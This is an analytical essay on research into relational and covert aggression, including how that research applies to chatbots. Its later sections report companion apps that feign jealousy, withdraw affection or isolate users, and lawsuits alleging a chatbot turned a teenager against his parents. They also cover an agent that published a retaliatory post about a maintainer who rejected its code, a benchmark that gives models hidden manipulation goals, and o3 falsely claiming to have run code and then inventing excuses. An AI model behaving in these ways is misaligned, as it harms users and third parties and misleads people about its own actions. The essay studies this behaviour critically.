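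The Finnish researchers had good reason to ask classmates. When they asked girls what they did when angry, the girls usually said they walked away, didn't answer or tried to talk things over. The same girls said that other girls sent anonymous letters, betrayed secrets, criticised people's hair and clothes behind their backs, or befriended one girl to make another jealous.

Lagerspetz and colleagues noted that self-ratings of aggression generally match peer ratings less well for girls than for boys. They suggested that people less readily recognise their own indirect acts as aggression. Embarrassment would have much the same effect. Asking girls to rate the acts in general could help separate the two explanations. If a girl calls leaving someone out cruel but says she has never done it, even though several classmates have seen her do it, she is more likely to be hiding it than failing to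 recognise it as aggression.

Teachers can report on children too young to fill out a questionnaire. A typical item describes a child who tells a peer they can't be friends unless the peer does what the child asks. In the American half of their study, Swit and colleagues used reports on 322 children from 18 teachers, or about 18 children per teacher. If one teacher readily calls remarks "exclusion", that affects the reports on a whole class, so the study contains less information than 322 independent reports would. Teachers also miss what children take care to hide from them.

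Direct observation can reduce the reliance on reputation. In one experiment with preschoolers, the psychologist Jamie Ostrov and colleagues gave groups of three children a picture to colour, with one coloured crayon and two white ones. The children had to share the coloured crayon or fight over it, and the researchers coded what they did. This method records every child's behaviour under the same conditions, but it can't detect rumours spread outside the session.

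Researchers usually use self-report for adolescents and adults, as most of the recent studies do. *Interplay of normative beliefs and behavior in developmental patterns* (Krahé and Busching, 2014) followed 1,854 students in Berlin over four yearly surveys. *Pressured to climb the social ladder* (Wright and Soudi, 2026) surveyed 767 American students in seventh grade and again in eighth. *Relational Aggression and Its Association with Other Forms of Aggression* (Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues, 2025) recruited about 200 Australians aged 18 to 25, mostly women, through social media.

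| Study | Who reports | Example | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Grotpeter | Classmates | Keeps people out of the group to get even | .83 |
| Krahé and Busching | Adolescents themselves | "I have excluded someone from our group" | .75 to .78 |
| Wright and Soudi | Adolescents themselves | "Gossip about a peer" to become popular | .86 and .83 |
| Skvarc and colleagues | Young adults themselves | "I have spread rumours to be mean" | .84 |
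| *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?* | Young adults themselves | Being cold to a friend until the friend gives in | .54 |
| The same study | Young adults themselves | Getting upset when a friend grows close to someone else | .63 |

The two low figures come from 571 people in Quebec aged 17 to 22, and the two-factor model fitted their answers well. Both studies drew on the same questionnaire, and the difference in the number of items explains little of the gap between these figures and the Australian one. The Australian alpha of .84 from nine items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.37, roughly twice that on the five-item Quebec scale. Five items that correlated as strongly as the Australian ones would still give an alpha of about .74.

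The way the researchers collected the answers may explain more. The Australians filled in an anonymous survey. In Quebec, research assistants read each question aloud, in person or by video, and wrote down the reply. Few people want to tell an interviewer that they freeze out their friends to get their way, and few participants said they did. If nearly everyone gives the lowest answer, the items have little variation to share, and alpha falls. Because the alphas were low, the researchers modelled each type of aggression as a latent factor, an estimate of what the items have in common, instead of using a simple total. This reduces the effect of random error, but it can't correct for acts that people didn't report.

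A high alpha doesn't guarantee a good scale either. Wright and Soudi's relational items include "Insult a peer", which most researchers would call verbal aggression. Such an item may raise alpha, because people who gossip also tend to insult. The Quebec item about getting upset is weak for a different reason, which is that it describes jealousy, and a jealous friend may do nothing about it.

### One kind of aggression or two

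In *Direct and Indirect Aggression During Childhood and Adolescence* (2008), Noel Card and colleagues combined 148 studies of almost 74,000 children and adolescents. They used "indirect" to include relational and social aggression, and "direct" for physical and verbal attacks. The average correlation between direct and indirect aggression was .76, well above Crick and Grotpeter's .54.

A correlation of .76 means that the two measures share about 58% of their variance (0.76² ≈ 0.58). If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the most directly aggressive sixth of children would also be in the most indirectly aggressive sixth, compared with 16% if the two were unrelated. The children who spread rumours are therefore mostly the same children who shove people. Some children do fit the popular picture of an outwardly sweet child who attacks only through gossip, but they are not typical of children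 who score high on indirect aggression.

The correlation could also understate or overstate how closely the two kinds of aggression are related. Random error in the measures lowers it. Correcting Crick and Grotpeter's .54 for the unreliability of their two scales, for example, gives about .61. But if the same person rates both kinds of aggression, the correlation can be too high, because a teacher who finds a boy exhausting may rate him higher on both.

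Card and colleagues' reply to the charge that these are one thing is that the two forms go with different problems. Direct aggression had the stronger links with conduct problems, poor peer relations and a lack of kind or helpful behaviour. After taking direct aggression into account, they found that indirect aggression went with depression, anxiety and similar problems. It also went with *more* kind and helpful behaviour, a result that is easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helpfulness correlates −0.30 with direct aggression and −0.15 with indirect aggression. Gossips are then less helpful than average. But in a regression that includes both forms, the coefficient for indirect aggression is

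(−0.15 − (0.76 × −0.30)) / (1 − 0.76²) ≈ +0.18

The sign flips because the comparison is now between children who are equally prone to open attacks. Among them, those who also gossip and exclude others may be more helpful because both gossip and helpfulness take social skill. This supports measuring open and relational aggression separately even though the two are correlated, but it gives no reason to treat gossip as a sign of kindness.

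Wright and Soudi's results fit the idea of socially skilled aggressors. Popular students, meaning those whom classmates saw as prominent and influential, reported more relational aggression a year later, even after the researchers controlled for the students' initial reports. Students whom classmates liked reported less. The link with popularity was stronger for students who felt that parents and friends wanted them to be popular. Classmates judged status and the students reported their own aggression, so one rater's overall impression of a student can't have produced the association.

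Krahé and Busching provide a different argument for treating physical and relational aggression as two forms. On a scale from 0 to 4, average physical aggression fell from 0.65 to 0.53 between the ages of about 13 and 16, while relational aggression rose from 0.63 to 0.68. The rise is tiny, but if the two were the same behaviour, their averages shouldn't move in opposite directions. Students who approved of relational aggression also reported more of it in later surveys. Even so, the hostility behind the two forms may be the same. Krahé and Busching expected adolescents to move from physical attacks to forms that adults are less likely to notice and punish, and a boy who makes that switch may be just as angry as before.

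### Sex differences

Crick and Grotpeter found that girls were more relationally aggressive than boys, an idea that popular books about "mean girls" made famous. Card and colleagues averaged many studies and found much less support for it. Their correlation between sex and indirect aggression was about .03, with girls scoring higher, so a randomly chosen girl would outscore a randomly chosen boy about 52% of the time. For direct aggression the correlation was about .29, and a random boy would outscore a random girl about two-thirds of the time.

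Individual studies disagree more than these averages suggest. In Krahé and Busching's study, boys reported slightly more relational aggression than girls in every survey. Swit and colleagues got inconsistent results from their American and New Zealand samples. Coyne and colleagues found no overall sex difference in aggression, although girls reported more gossip and boys more hitting. The young women in Quebec reported more reactive relational aggression than the men, but some items on that scale concern being upset, which women may be more willing to admit.

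The disagreement arises partly because researchers ask different questions. Österman, Björkqvist and colleagues, in *Cross-cultural evidence of female indirect aggression*, collected peer ratings of 2,094 children and adolescents in Finland, Israel, Italy and Poland. In every country, girls used indirect aggression more than any other form. This could be true even if boys used just as much of it but also did a lot of hitting and shouting. Salmivalli and Kaukiainen (2004) found a similar pattern among 526 children aged 10 to 14. Boys were on average more aggressive both directly and indirectly. But when the researchers sorted the children by their mix of aggressive behaviour, the group that relied mainly on indirect aggression consisted of girls.

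So the stereotype may be roughly right about which children attack *only* by indirect means, but wrong about who does most of the attacking. It may also affect how people report aggression. The Quebec researchers note that people see women as more gossipy and judge relational aggression more harshly when a woman commits it.

### Adults at work and among friends

Adults usually have more to lose from an open fight than children do. Björkqvist, Österman and Lagerspetz (1994), in *Sex Differences in Covert Aggression Among Adults*, proposed that an aggressor weighs the likely effect of an attack against its danger. Disguise makes an attack less dangerous, so adults should favour it where they can't easily escape the consequences. *Circuitous Harm* likewise describes how people may prefer nondirect aggression at work. Ingram (2013), in *From hitting to tattling to gossip*, proposed that physical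 aggression within human groups declined partly because status came to depend on prestige and people competed over reputations. On this view, gossip also has an honest use, since a group can learn from it who cheats.

Björkqvist and colleagues surveyed more than 300 university employees and distinguished two kinds of covert aggression. Social manipulation includes backbiting, spreading false rumours and refusing to speak to someone. The other kind, which they called rational-appearing aggression, includes interrupting colleagues, questioning their judgement and criticising their work unfairly, disguised as reasonable professional conduct. Men used more rational-appearing aggression, and women used more social manipulation.

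Rational-appearing aggression is close to what Simon means by covert aggression, and it is just as hard to tell from honest behaviour. A professor who calls a colleague's grant proposal weak may be undermining a rival, or the proposal may be weak. If an item includes the word "unfairly", the person answering has to decide what was unfair, and that person often wrote the proposal. It would be better to compare the professor's reviews of proposals of similar quality from rivals and friends, with the quality preferably judged by someone who doesn't know who wrote them.

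The Indirect Aggression Scales, which Forrest, Eatough and Shevlin published in 2005 in *Measuring Adult Indirect Aggression*, are the closest thing to a tested version of a clinical list. People use one scale to report what they have done and the other to report what others have done to them. Each scale has 25 items, which factor analysis sorted into three groups: social exclusion, such as turning others against someone; malicious humour, such as sarcasm and mockery in public; and guilt induction, which means trying to influence people by making them feel guilty.

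Two of these factors resemble guilt-tripping and shaming, which Simon also lists separately. But the guilt-induction items include pretending to be hurt so that the other person feels bad, which Simon would probably call playing the victim. In these data, guilt-tripping and playing the victim seem to belong to one habit and public ridicule to another. This supports Simon's distinction between guilt-tripping and shaming, but counts against his distinction between guilt-tripping and playing the victim. His case histories could not test either distinction.

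Guilt induction is an odd item for a scale of indirect aggression, because someone who says "after all I've done for you" speaks directly to the target, who knows who said it. Name-calling, another item on the scales, is just as direct. The adult literature has come to use "indirect" for most ways of hurting people without hitting them. Vaillancourt and Farrell, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, count eye-rolling as indirect aggression. They add that people often call such behaviour in adults passive-aggressive, "although there is nothing passive about it", a complaint that Simon shares.

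The adult research also complicates the clinical picture of manipulators and their victims. Skvarc and colleagues expected to find a group of young adults who mainly committed relational aggression, but did not. Their analysis identified 46 people who were mostly victims, 31 who reported high levels of both aggression and victimization, and a larger group who reported little of either. Those who reported both had about five times the uninvolved group's odds of having committed some aggressive act in the past year, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 19. Pure aggressors may be too rare to form a group in a sample of this size. They may also be the people least likely to describe themselves honestly, and someone who claimed to be the injured party, sincerely or not, would be classed as a victim.

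Guilt-tripping and ridicule are only part of Simon's catalogue, which also includes denying an act, playing it down and changing the subject. None of the 25 items on the Indirect Aggression Scales covers these three tactics, and neither do the children's measures. Researchers on relational aggression want to know how people hurt each other, so a girl who starts a rumour gets the same score whether she later admits it or denies it.

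## Whether a chatbot can commit relational aggression

Questionnaires on relational aggression list particular acts, so we can check which ones a chatbot could perform. Four recur: withdrawing friendship until one gets one's way, ignoring someone in anger, leaving someone out of a group, and spreading rumours. Researchers first wrote such items for children in the same classroom, whereas a user and a chatbot usually share only a private conversation.

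### Four acts in a private chat

Withdrawing friendship is the tactic that applies most easily to chatbots, because it needs only two parties. A companion app, which is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant, can tell a user that it will stop loving her unless she stays online. The threat works only if she values the relationship, so it would not affect someone who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets.

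A chatbot usually can't ignore someone, because chat software normally runs the model on every message and displays the output. The chatbot can be curt, but it can't stay silent unless the developer has built in a way to delay replies or block the user. There can be good reasons to build one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a companion might impose a timeout after abusive exchanges and remain less engaged until the user tries to make up. A researcher whose questionnaire didn't cover the abuse could record this as the silent treatment.

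Excluding someone requires a group, and a conversation between one user and a chatbot isn't one. Knox and colleagues add that current AI systems often work poorly with several people at once. An app that works best with one person gives its user a reason to be alone, so it could isolate her a little without excluding her from anything.

Spreading a rumour means telling it to someone other than its victim, so a chatbot can't do this to a user while talking only to her. It can, however, tell her false things about her friends. If she mentions that her friend Priya cancelled dinner, the chatbot might reply that Priya has probably been making excuses for months.

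| Act | Towards the user | Towards someone the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing friendship until one gets one's way | Possible, if the user values the friendship | No, the chatbot has no friendship with them to withdraw |
| Ignoring someone in anger | Possible, if the app can withhold replies | No, they aren't talking to it |
| Leaving someone out of a group | No, it needs a group chat or another shared space | Only by persuading the user to do it |
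| Spreading rumours | No, it needs another listener | Yes, with the user as the listener |

A private chat therefore does contain a possible third party, namely the user, whom the chatbot can turn against a friend.

### What Replika users posted

The largest study of such behaviour concerns an older system. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023, mostly before ChatGPT's release. From these they extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, and judged that 10,371 of the excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour by Replika.

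Two researchers first coded 400 excerpts with categories from existing lists of AI harms. These left out things that matter in a relationship, such as manipulation and infidelity, so the researchers added categories from the literature on relationships between people. Their agreement (kappa) on a new set of 400 was above 0.67 for every category. They then divided another 1,200 excerpts between them, and the language model GPT-4o coded the remaining 33,390. Its kappa with the human coders was 0.66 on the 2,000 excerpts they had coded. When the researchers checked 30 of the excerpts it had flagged in each category, kappa was 0.75.

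These figures are respectable but less reliable for the rare categories. Manipulation makes up about 1% of the whole dataset. If it was equally common in the 400 excerpts that both researchers coded, only about four of those excerpts contained it. GPT-4o also seems to have flagged harm more readily than the researchers. They found harm in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7%. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371.

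The choice of excerpts matters more than either problem. People tend to post conversations that were funny, touching or alarming. Some Replika users also gave the chatbot virtual guns and knives to see what it would do. The 29.3% therefore applies only to posted conversations and doesn't measure how often Replika behaved badly in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues classed 25.9% of the harmful behaviour as "relational transgression", which they define as breaking the explicit or implicit rules of a relationship. The concept comes from research on couples and other close relationships, and it differs from relational aggression. A husband who forgets an anniversary breaks a rule of his marriage, but he isn't using the marriage to hurt his wife. A girl who spreads a rumour about a classmate she barely knows is relationally aggressive, even though they have no relationship whose rules she could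 break.

| Type of transgression | Share of harmful behaviour | What the coders counted | When it would be relational aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | 13.2% | Inconsiderate or dismissive replies | If Replika withheld attention to punish the user or get something |
| Control | 6.2% | Coercion and claims of dominance | If the pressure worked through the relationship |
| Manipulation | 3.5% | Emotional blackmail, deception, pushing in-app purchases | If Replika made its affection depend on the user giving in |
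| Infidelity | 3.0% | Romantic or sexual interest in others | If the aim was to make the user jealous |

About half of the transgressions are disregard, such as Replika changing the subject when a user said that their daughter had been bullied. A reply like that can hurt, but a system that has lost track of the conversation would produce it too. In one published example of manipulation, Replika asked for a necklace after the user had run short of virtual coins. The request may be a sales technique, but Replika didn't threaten to withdraw affection.

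The closest matches are among the examples of control and manipulation, such as Replika expressing jealousy when users talked about their human relationships. Together these two categories contain 1,004 excerpts, or 2.8% of all those collected, and only some would meet the definition of relational aggression.

### Jealousy and isolation in newer companions

More recent evidence is more detailed but comes from far fewer people. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between ages 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. The researchers recruited online and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences, so dramatic relationships are probably overrepresented.

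One woman's account comes very close to the questionnaire item about withdrawing friendship. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to work to win him back. She kept sending messages throughout, so the block was probably part of the story and the chatbot kept replying. The app limited free messages each day, and during a quarrel she soon ran out and had to pay for more. The company therefore had a financial incentive to encourage quarrels, but her account can't show that anyone designed them, because a model trained on romantic fiction would produce some anyway.

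Another woman told her companion on Character.AI, a site where users can talk to invented characters, that she had a boyfriend in real life. It asked why she had another man. She didn't leave her boyfriend, but she began hiding the relationship from the chatbot by calling him "my boy best friend", which got a slightly better response. When she travelled to his city, her phone showed notifications asking why she was with someone else.

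Some companions act jealous because somebody wrote their characters that way. A third participant's companion told her to change out of a dress because it would attract attention at a party. The companion had seemed like a gentleman at first, but another user had based it on a character with a mental illness from a book she didn't know. Knox and colleagues point out that Character.AI also offers a character called "possessive boyfriend". Unlike people who choose that character, she had not asked for jealousy.

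In other cases nobody chose a jealous character. Knox and colleagues recall that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a search product, told the reporter Kevin Roose that he and his wife didn't love each other and that he was really in love with the chatbot. Roose had just said that he was happily married. This fits the last row of the table of acts, since the chatbot disparaged his wife's feelings for him to Roose, whose opinion of them mattered most.

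Chatbots can also turn users against other people just by agreeing with the users' complaints. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that if you tell her companion about a problem with your boyfriend, he will say that you are right and your boyfriend is wrong. A chatbot that agrees with users about everything will side with them against their partners, so doing this isn't necessarily a sign of jealousy. Researchers could test for jealousy by giving a companion the same complaint about two boyfriends, one who wants to spend every evening with the user and one who is away at sea. An agreeable chatbot should criticise both equally, but a jealous one should be harder on the boyfriend who takes up the user's time.

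Companions also don't always discourage other relationships. When one participant said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, but added that she would always have her companion. Another participant's parents didn't want her to go to a concert. Her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't. A good friend might say the same once, but it would be more worrying if the companion said it whenever she disagreed with anyone.

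Relationships can suffer without any such remarks. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and reports damage to relationships with family and friends in 2.1% of posts. Some of these posts described relatives intervening or human partners who were uncomfortable with the chatbot. In such cases the damage may come from other people's disapproval, whatever the chatbot said about them.

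The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. Two Texas families sued Character.AI's maker in December 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *A.F. Et Al. v. Character Technologies, Et Al* (2024), their complaint alleges that the chatbots convinced a 17-year-old, J.F., that his parents were doing nothing for his health and safety. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case, says chatbots also suggested that murdering his parents was a justified response to limits on his screen time. In Penley (2025), *Texas family sues Character.AI after chatbot allegedly encouraged autistic son to harm*, a Texas mother says of her son that the chatbot "had turned him against us", as an abuser might. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, and his office listed isolation among the things the site had encouraged, according to K105's *KY sues company that created Character.AI, chatbot blamed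 on 2 teenage suicides*.

If J.F.'s chatbots did tell him that his parents didn't care about him, they damaged the parents' relationship with their son by talking only to him. Suggesting murder is a different and much worse act. No court has ruled on whether the claims are true. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that the court dismissed the Texas case on 21 October 2026 at both sides' request. By then no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

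### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A chatbot that can post on the internet can reach people other than its user. Developers call such a system an agent when the language model can take actions, such as editing files or publishing web pages, with little supervision. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) confirms that he did so under Matplotlib's rules on AI contributions.

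The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post about him. Shambaugh quotes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprints. The post called him insecure and prejudiced and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent also linked to the post in the project's discussion and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). The agent later apologised.

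Crick and Grotpeter's definition requires that the attack was meant to seriously damage Shambaugh's friendships or his place among his peers. The part about peers fits fairly well, because Shambaugh's fellow maintainers were likely to see the link and an accusation of prejudice could lower his standing with them. Most other readers were strangers, and harm to someone's reputation among strangers is closer to social aggression, which targets status more generally.

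Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, though he thinks it would work today against the right person. He was an unusually hard target because he understood how such agents work and spent hours that day writing a reply. But the definition depends on what the behaviour was meant to do, so a failed attack still counts.

The agent's second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), is direct evidence of a hostile aim. It describes the first post as a "counterattack" and a "takedown", and lists among its lessons that research is "weaponizable". If a person had written this, it would be close to a confession. But a language model could have picked up these words from the many online feuds in its training data, and whether a program can intend anything is a separate question.

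Parts of the post resembled an honest complaint. The agent objected that Shambaugh had merged his own 25% speed improvement but closed its 36% one, and a frustrated human contributor might have made the same point. But the post also offered a theory about his insecurity, which that argument didn't need, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. False details alone don't make an attack. Soon afterwards, a reporter at Ars Technica used AI while covering the story and published quotes from Shambaugh that he had never said. Those could also have harmed his reputation, but nobody was trying to hurt him.

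The agent openly declared that it was fighting, so the attack was not covert in Simon's sense. The agent also signed the post and sent Shambaugh the link, so the aggression was not indirect on its part, though its operator stayed hidden.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a follow-up on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the statement. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but had often answered the agent's reports with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

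Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The activity record in an earlier instalment on The Shamblog shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, so a human impostor is unlikely. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the post, because that would have taken only one message.

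Researchers could test the first explanation by giving agents the same file and the same rejection a few hundred times, with and without the line about not standing down. If many of the agents published attacks, it would be more plausible that this agent needed no order to do so. But the operator had switched between several companies' models, so if researchers couldn't reproduce the attack, that might only mean they had picked the wrong model.

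If the operator ordered the attack, it was a clear case of indirect aggression by a human, who used the agent as the third party.

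## Minimization, denial and rationalization

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. This may be true, although a reader of Simon's catalogue could classify it as denial. Denial, minimization and rationalization are all responses to an accusation. In denial, the accused person says they didn't do it. In minimization, they admit the act but understate the harm. In rationalization, they admit the act, and often the harm too, but offer an excuse.

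Minimization has an honest counterpart in fair reassurance, denial in a true denial, and rationalization in a good reason. In the pairs below, Nina has borrowed her sister's car and returned it with a mark on the door.

| | The tactic | Its honest twin |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Nina says she didn't hit the gatepost, and the video shows that she did | Nina says she didn't hit the gatepost, and the video shows that a van hit the car |
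| Minimization | Nina says it's only a scratch, and the repair costs $900 | Nina says it's only a scratch, and the repair costs $20 |
| Rationalization | Nina says she swerved to miss a dog, and the video shows an empty road | Nina says she swerved to miss a dog, and the video shows a dog |

Nina says the same thing in both halves of each row, so a coder who reads only her words can't tell which half is the tactic. With a record of the event, the coder can tell whether a denial is true. To judge minimization, the coder also needs a standard of harm, since $900 is a nuisance to some people and a month's rent to others. Rationalization is the hardest to judge, because a reason can be true without being the reason she acted on. Even if there was a dog, Nina may have swerved because she was reading a text.

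A change of answer is often more informative than any single answer. Suppose Nina says she never touched the gatepost, then sees the video and says it was only a tap. Her first statement was false, but it may have been sincere if she didn't feel the bump.

### Excuses that come before the act

Criminologists have studied excuses for much longer than Simon has. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) asked why young offenders break rules that they seem to believe in. They argued that offenders learn justifications for setting a rule aside on a particular occasion, and they described five types.

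| Technique | In the offender's words | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I didn't mean it" | Rationalization |
| Denial of injury | "I didn't really hurt anybody" | Minimization |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming to them" | Rationalization |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "Everybody's picking on me" | None, since it is about the accusers |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I didn't do it for myself" | Rationalization |

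Three of the five techniques have "denial" in their names, but an offender can use any of the five while admitting the act. This makes sense if the excuse has to convince the offender too. A boy who is about to take a car can't persuade himself that it would be all right by saying "I never took the car", although that lie may later fool a policeman.

Sykes and Matza thought that excuses often come before the act and make it possible. A boy who tells himself beforehand that the owner can afford the loss has no accuser yet, which fits poorly with Simon's view that an aggressor's denials and excuses are a form of attack. Sykes and Matza also warned against dismissing delinquents' guilt as a "purely manipulative gesture". But they admitted that much of the evidence for this guilt was clinical or impressionistic, which makes it about as strong as Simon's evidence for the opposite conclusion. Maruna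 and Copes's 2005 review of five decades of this research found that such excuses are common among offenders, but that researchers still disagreed about whether the excuses cause offending.

The psychologist Albert Bandura called a similar process moral disengagement, the ways people switch off the self-criticism that normally stops them from doing harm. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, measured it in 799 students aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The students rated how much they agreed with 32 excuses, such as that teasing doesn't really hurt anyone. Those who agreed more were more aggressive by their own and their classmates' ratings. The correlation with classmates' ratings was .46 in elementary school and .29 in junior high.

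The researchers had written four items for each of eight kinds of excuse, but factor analysis found only one factor. Children who accepted one kind tended to accept the others, much as Simon's manipulators use several tactics together. The factor accounted for just 16% of the variance, though, so the excuses are far from interchangeable. Bandura and colleagues also grouped the items into four sets and correlated each set with the children's behaviour:

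| Set of excuses | Items | Aggression | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the act sound worthy or mild | 12 | .34 | .42 |
| Blaming or dehumanizing the victim | 8 | .33 | .39 |
| Disowning responsibility | 8 | .16 | .19 |
| Misrepresenting the harm | 4 | .15 | .21 |

Misrepresenting the harm, which is the closest to minimization, has only a weak link with bad behaviour. Part of the reason is that the set has only four items. If all the items correlate about equally, the full scale's alpha of .82 implies an alpha of about .36 for four items and .63 for twelve. Dividing each correlation by the square root of its alpha gives

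0.21 / √0.36 ≈ 0.35 for misrepresenting the harm

0.42 / √0.63 ≈ 0.53 for making the act sound worthy or mild

The gap in the delinquency column shrinks but remains. The two stronger sets resemble two other tactics on Simon's list, playing the servant and vilifying the victim, so the study supports those entries better than it supports minimization.

Bandura and colleagues also found that students who accepted more excuses expected to feel less guilt. In Bandura's theory, the excuses reduce the guilt. Simon would expect the same correlation, because he thinks disturbed characters have little guilt to begin with. A statistical model built on Bandura's theory fitted the data well, and one that treated the excuses, the low guilt and the bad behaviour as effects of a hostile temperament fitted badly. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the fit can't show what came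 first. Laboratory experiments are better evidence that excuses have effects of their own. In one that Bandura and colleagues cite, people behaved more aggressively when an assault was given a milder name.

### Denial by convicted offenders

One way to test whether denial reveals a dangerous character is to see whether convicted offenders who deny their crimes reoffend more often. Researchers have done this mostly with men convicted of sexual offences, whose treatment programmes have often required them to admit what they did. Hanson and Bussière's *Predicting Relapse* (1998) combined 61 follow-up studies, some of which recorded denial. The correlation between denying the offence and committing another sexual offence was about .02. On average, 13.4% of the men across all the studies reoffended sexually. In a group with that overall rate, if half the men denied their crimes, a correlation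 of .02 would mean that about 14.1% of the deniers and 12.7% of the others reoffended.

Opposite effects in different groups can average out to nearly zero. In *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders* (2007), Kevin Nunes and colleagues followed 489 men. Denial was associated with more reoffending among men whose records suggested a low risk, and with less among those at high risk. Further analysis traced much of this pattern to men who had abused members of their own families, among whom deniers reoffended more. A man who goes home to a family that believes his denial may have easier access to his victim, so denial could increase the danger even if it revealed nothing about his character.

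Some attitudes do predict reoffending, and *Sex Offender Recidivism* lists beliefs that support rape and sexual assault among the established risk factors. A man who says that the victim wanted it is excusing the act in a way that would also let him do it again. Someone who says "I didn't do it" may still agree that the act would have been wrong, and a few who say it are innocent. Clinicians therefore have good reason to listen for rationalization, but much less reason to treat a flat denial as a sign that someone will reoffend. These studies counted new offences, however, and a false denial can hurt a victim badly even if the offender never commits another crime.

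### CogManip and the missing accusation

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, looked for denial and 13 other strategies, plus one they call doubling down, in chatbots. They tested 13 models, from the early GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were 1,000 scenarios, 200 each about emotional support, rules with unclear boundaries, civic issues, consumer choices and life planning. Each test went as follows:

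1. The researchers gave the model a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the objective.
2. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. Before each reply, the tested model wrote down its strategy where the simulated user couldn't see it.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, read both the strategies and the replies and scored 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10.

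The scores therefore measure how models pursue an objective that someone has given them, and can't show how often they manipulate people without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 points. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although people rate its general ability about as highly.

"Doubling down" means defending an error with bad arguments after the user has pointed it out. "Fact denial" means denying something the user has described experiencing. Neither appeared in 13,000 dialogues. Obfuscation comes closest to minimization because it includes redefining terms to play down a risk. It averaged between 2 and 3 points. Yue and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback and safety examples strongly penalizes blunt gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or perception), so models would use subtler methods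 such as obfuscation instead.

A simpler explanation for the absence of doubling down is that none of the scenarios included an accusation against the assistant. They all begin with a user seeking advice or comfort about their own life. The simulated user had instructions to treat the answers critically, so it could object to one, but the researchers had not planted any errors for it to find. Under the judge's rules, doubling down also counted only if the assistant had planned, in its private strategy, not to give way, so sincerely defending a mistake would not have counted.

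The number of dialogues is little reassurance here. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about 0.02% for 13,000 dialogues. But if a user pointed out an error in only 100 of them, the limit on how often models double down when challenged is about 3%. If no user pointed out an error, the benchmark provides no evidence on the matter.

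Fact denial is different, because people who want comfort constantly describe things that have happened to them. Training may well explain why the models didn't contradict them. Contradicting someone's memories may also rarely help to sell them a watch or keep them talking. Even so, a score of exactly zero is odd, because the judge was told to award points for the slightest sign of a strategy and not to "give 0 lightly". Those instructions would normally produce a few false positives. A mismatch between labels in the scoring software could also produce a zero. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, so their scores for these two strategies could rule that out.

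The obfuscation scores have the opposite problem, since they probably include some honest answers. The judge was also told to count it as obfuscation when an assistant avoided a clear choice between two options for two turns in a row. But in the consumer scenarios, neither option was supposed to be obviously better, so an honest adviser might well say that it depends. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its obfuscation score went up. Across models and scenario types, obfuscation had almost no correlation (−.08) with how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, whereas emotional blackmail had a strong negative one.

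A better test of doubling down would plant a false figure in the assistant's first answer and have the user correct it. In half of the dialogues, the figure should instead be right and the user's correction wrong, because otherwise a model that gives in to every complaint would look perfectly honest.

### Models questioned about their own errors

The research group Transluce reported conversations of this kind in April 2025. Its testers talked to a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model had no tool for running code, but it often said that it had run some, in one case on a laptop. In another conversation, it gave a large number and said it had checked that it was prime. When the user objected that it wasn't, o3 agreed but blamed a copying error. It later said it had lost the real prime when it closed the program.

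In this reply, the model admitted that the number was wrong but rationalized the error with an event that never happened. The excuse also protected the model's earlier false statement that it had run a program. Transluce searched for such conversations, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

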